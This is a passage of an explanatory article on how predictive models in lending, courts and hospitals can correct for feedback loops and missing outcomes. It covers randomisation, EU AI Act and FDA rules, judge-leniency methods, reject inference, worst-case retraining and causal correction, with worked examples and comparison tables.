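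A less contentious option is to randomise between actions when nobody knows which is better. In *Prediction without intervention*, Flagel (2026) discusses models that predict missed medical appointments. Successful reminders spoil the refitting of these models just as successful treatment does, so Flagel argues that any system acting on its own predictions must randomise its actions. One trial Flagel cites randomly sent patients at 14 Israeli hospitals one of nine versions of a text reminder. Every patient got a reminder, and nobody knew in advance which version would work best. With the best version, 14.2% of patients missed their appointment, compared with 21.1% with the standard one.

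Such a trial shows which reminder works, but not what would happen without a reminder, so it can't replace a holdout set. For systems that analyse patients' messages, Flagel also recommends letting people accept reminders but refuse the analysis, without losing any care.

### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. High-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

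This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the resulting regulation postponed the deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (updated October 2026), also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time.

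The article does not require randomisation. A lender could argue that exploring band B is a suitable measure, since the lender's wrong estimate for the band keeps the band's repayments out of its data. It is less clear whether a model that the lender refits once a year "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

Both the EU and the US make it easier to update a model if the developer plans the changes in advance. Under the AI Act, changes to a learning system don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in the original one. In the US, a 2022 law lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

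Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned in 2023 that freedom to update a model could let bias go unnoticed. This can happen if a plan tests each new version only on recent patients, because a naively refitted score would pass that test.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Where randomising decisions is not allowed, differences between human decision-makers can provide some of the missing information. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used these differences to compare algorithms with judges, using a method called contraction.

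Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 70 fail to return to court. A lenient judge releases 90 of another 100. A researcher uses the model to pick the 20 riskiest of those 90 and treats them as detained. If 9 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The researcher knows the outcomes for these 70 because the lenient judge released them all.

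This requires the two groups of defendants to be alike, which random assignment ensures on average. The method can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's, or show what would happen to defendants whom every judge detains. The studies found that algorithms could outperform some judges. Later work applied the method to immigration detention, using differences in release rates between prisons.

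Chen and colleagues use the same differences to train a model. Let Z identify the decision-maker, and let D be 1 if the applicant gets a loan. Under their assumptions, the repayment rate for applicants with features X is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two loan officers, this is the number of extra repayments under the lenient officer divided by the number of extra loans.

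In band C, loan officers relied on impressions that nobody recorded, and the true repayment rate is 65%. Suppose that, of every 100 applicants, a strict officer would approve 20, of whom 17 would repay. A lenient officer would approve the same 20 and another 40, and 43 of the 60 would repay. If each officer sees half the applicants, a model fitted to all the loans estimates a repayment rate of 75% (60 of 80), so the lender would wrongly approve the whole band. The formula gives the true rate, (43 − 17)/(60 − 20) = 65%.

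The 65% estimate is correct only because the 40 applicants on whom the officers disagree repay at the same rate as the whole band. The calculation implies that 22 of the 40 applicants both officers reject would repay. If only 14 would, the band's true rate would be 57%, but the formula would still give 65%. Chen and colleagues consider their general version of this equal-rate condition too strong for many uses, so they also calculate a range without assuming it. The lenient officer's records show that at least 43 in 100 applicants would repay and at least 17 would default, so the band's rate lies between 43% and 83%. That range includes the 70% break-even rate, so the lender still doesn't know whether to approve the band.

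The method also stops working when a lender replaces its officers with one model and one threshold, because decisions no longer vary from officer to officer. The lender could randomly assign applicants to a threshold of 70% or 55%, but that would still be randomisation.

### Treating agreement as evidence

When experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, they may be right, so De-Arteaga and colleagues use the experts' judgement to fill in missing outcomes. They fit a model to the experts' decisions. If the model predicts that a case has less than a 5% chance of receiving the decision that would reveal its outcome, they add the case to the training data with the outcome the experts expected. Standard corrections such as weighting can then handle the remaining cases, provided that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

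On the child maltreatment hotline data, the method made little difference on the real records but corrected the model's errors in the artificial version. The artificial version was built so that confident rejections were right, so this result is weak evidence about whether real experts are right when they agree.

Decision-makers can also agree because they share a prejudice. If every loan officer had refused every applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, the method would record all those applicants as defaulters. For band B, it would add 10,000 invented defaults and lower the estimate from 60% to about 0%.

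Lending has a further problem even when the experts are right. Officers who correctly believe that 65% of applicants in a band would repay will reject them all, because that rate is below break-even. Their agreement shows that the loans would be unprofitable, not that every applicant would default. The method suits cases where a confident rejection means the outcome is almost certain.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

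Reject inference uses a model to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid. It avoids the need for a truly random sample of loans, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* describes as very expensive because it includes high-risk people who would normally get no credit. The simplest version labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another labels them using a cut-off on the current model's score. Parcelling divides rejected applicants into score ranges and randomly labels a share of each as defaulters, usually assuming a higher default rate than among approved applicants with similar scores.

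Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious method, bias-aware self-learning. It labels only a selected part of the rejected group and uses one type of model for labelling and another for scoring. They tested it on the 1,967 random loans. The last column gives the average over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
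| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by a score cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight the approved cases | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method avoided about 18 bad loans per 1,000, while the crudest added 75. In simulations, bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selection, and it helped mainly when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants.

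Guessed outcomes were more useful for checking a model than for training it. To estimate how a model would perform on all applicants, Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned random outcomes to the rejected applicants, using probabilities from an existing score, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a 50% loss on defaults, they estimated that better evaluation gained $29.27 per loan, compared with $2.97 from better training.

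The result depends on how accurate the existing score is for rejected applicants. In simulations, even quite inaccurate scores gave better evaluations than ignoring these applicants. But a lender that draws outcomes for band B from its own 60% estimate will find 60% again. The lender also has to store data on people it refused, which raises privacy concerns. Kozodoi and colleagues could tell good guesses from bad ones only because the company had made some loans at random.

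### Retraining for the worst case

A lender can estimate a range for the repayment rate of rejected applicants instead of guessing a single outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues assume a limit, L, on how fast the repayment rate can change as applicants' features change. If approved applicants with a certain profile repay at a rate α, then rejected applicants at a distance d from that profile would repay at a rate between α − Ld and α + Ld. The lender calculates such a range from each group it has approved, now or in the past, and keeps only the part that all the ranges share.

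It then refits the model using real outcomes for approved applicants and a pessimistic loss for the rest. Let ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ be the losses if the applicant defaults or repays, and let l and u be the ends of the range. The pessimistic loss is

ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)))

This is always higher than the true expected loss, and it is smooth enough to minimise by standard methods.

In the two-band example, band A repays at 90%. If the lender assumes that band B's rate is within 25 points of that, the rate must be between 65% and 100%. The best prediction under logarithmic loss is about 79%, and the lender approves the band. If the limit is 50 points, the range is 40% to 100%, the prediction is about 65%, and the lender rejects the band. With no limit, the prediction is 50%. The decision depends on what the lender assumed about the difference between the bands, so an approval isn't evidence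 that band B is worth approving.

Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the stable model that complete data would produce, provided retraining on complete data would converge. This distance shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or the ranges get narrower. They did not prove that the worst-case method converges. The stable model also may not be the best one.

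In the lending simulation, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to 8 percentage points. The method's loss closely matched that of a lender with complete data. A rival method that fills in the missing labels also closely matched that lender's loss in two of the settings, although its model ended further from the stable one. Setting L 50% too high or too low barely affected the loss.

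But the lender cannot learn L from approved applicants alone, because two populations can look identical above the threshold and differ below it. An expert could propose a safe value, but otherwise the lender has to approve some people at random. With 2,000 random approvals, the estimate of L was 0.287, nearly double the true value of 0.15, yet the loss rose by only 0.001. The method may therefore need only one experiment rather than continuous exploration.

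### Correcting for the score's effect on treatment

For a hospital, the missing information is how patients would have fared without the score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, show how to calculate this if the score affects patients only through recorded actions, such as treatment. The hospital must also record everything else that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If Z stands for the treatment and these other factors, then

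E[Y | X, no score] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, score in use] | X, no score ]

The inner part is the risk for each kind of patient under each treatment, and the hospital estimates it from current records. The outer part averages these risks over the treatments doctors would choose without the score. To learn these choices, the hospital can ask doctors to write down their intended treatment before they see the score.

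Suppose 1,000 similar patients each have a 50% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors who see the score treat 800 of them, so 80 treated patients and 100 untreated patients have bad outcomes. Refitting the model without correcting for treatment therefore gives a risk of 18%. If doctors had intended to treat only 200 before they saw the score, the corrected estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. This is the risk under ordinary care, which a holdout set would also have measured.

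Boeken and colleagues proved that outcomes recorded under the current score are not enough on their own. They then tried the correction on an invented example in which about half the cases had a bad outcome before a score came into use and about 3% did afterwards. Naive retraining would have undone the improvement. The correction predicted the resulting rise of 47 percentage points in bad outcomes before the retrained score was deployed, and it also recovered the original risk.

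The example offers limited reassurance because the regression had to extrapolate to untreated high-risk cases. The data contained none, since everyone above the score's threshold received treatment. In a hospital, the true relation might have a different shape. The correction also fails if doctors choose whom to treat using signs they don't record, or if their stated intentions differ from what they would do.

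The table compares the data and assumptions that each substitute requires.

| Substitute | Data needed | Key assumption | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in leniency | Decisions by several people with randomly assigned cases | Cases on which they disagree are typical, if the lender wants a single estimate | Cases that everyone rejects |
| Expert agreement | Records of expert decisions | Experts are right when they agree | Shared prejudice or error |
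| Reject inference | Features of rejected applicants | The existing model is roughly right about them | Its errors may carry over |
| Worst-case retraining | Features of rejected applicants and a limit on how fast outcomes vary | The limit is valid | The range of possible outcomes, which may include the threshold |
| Causal correction | Treatments, intended treatments and other shared causes | The records are complete, and similar patients receive different treatments | Unrecorded causes and missing combinations |
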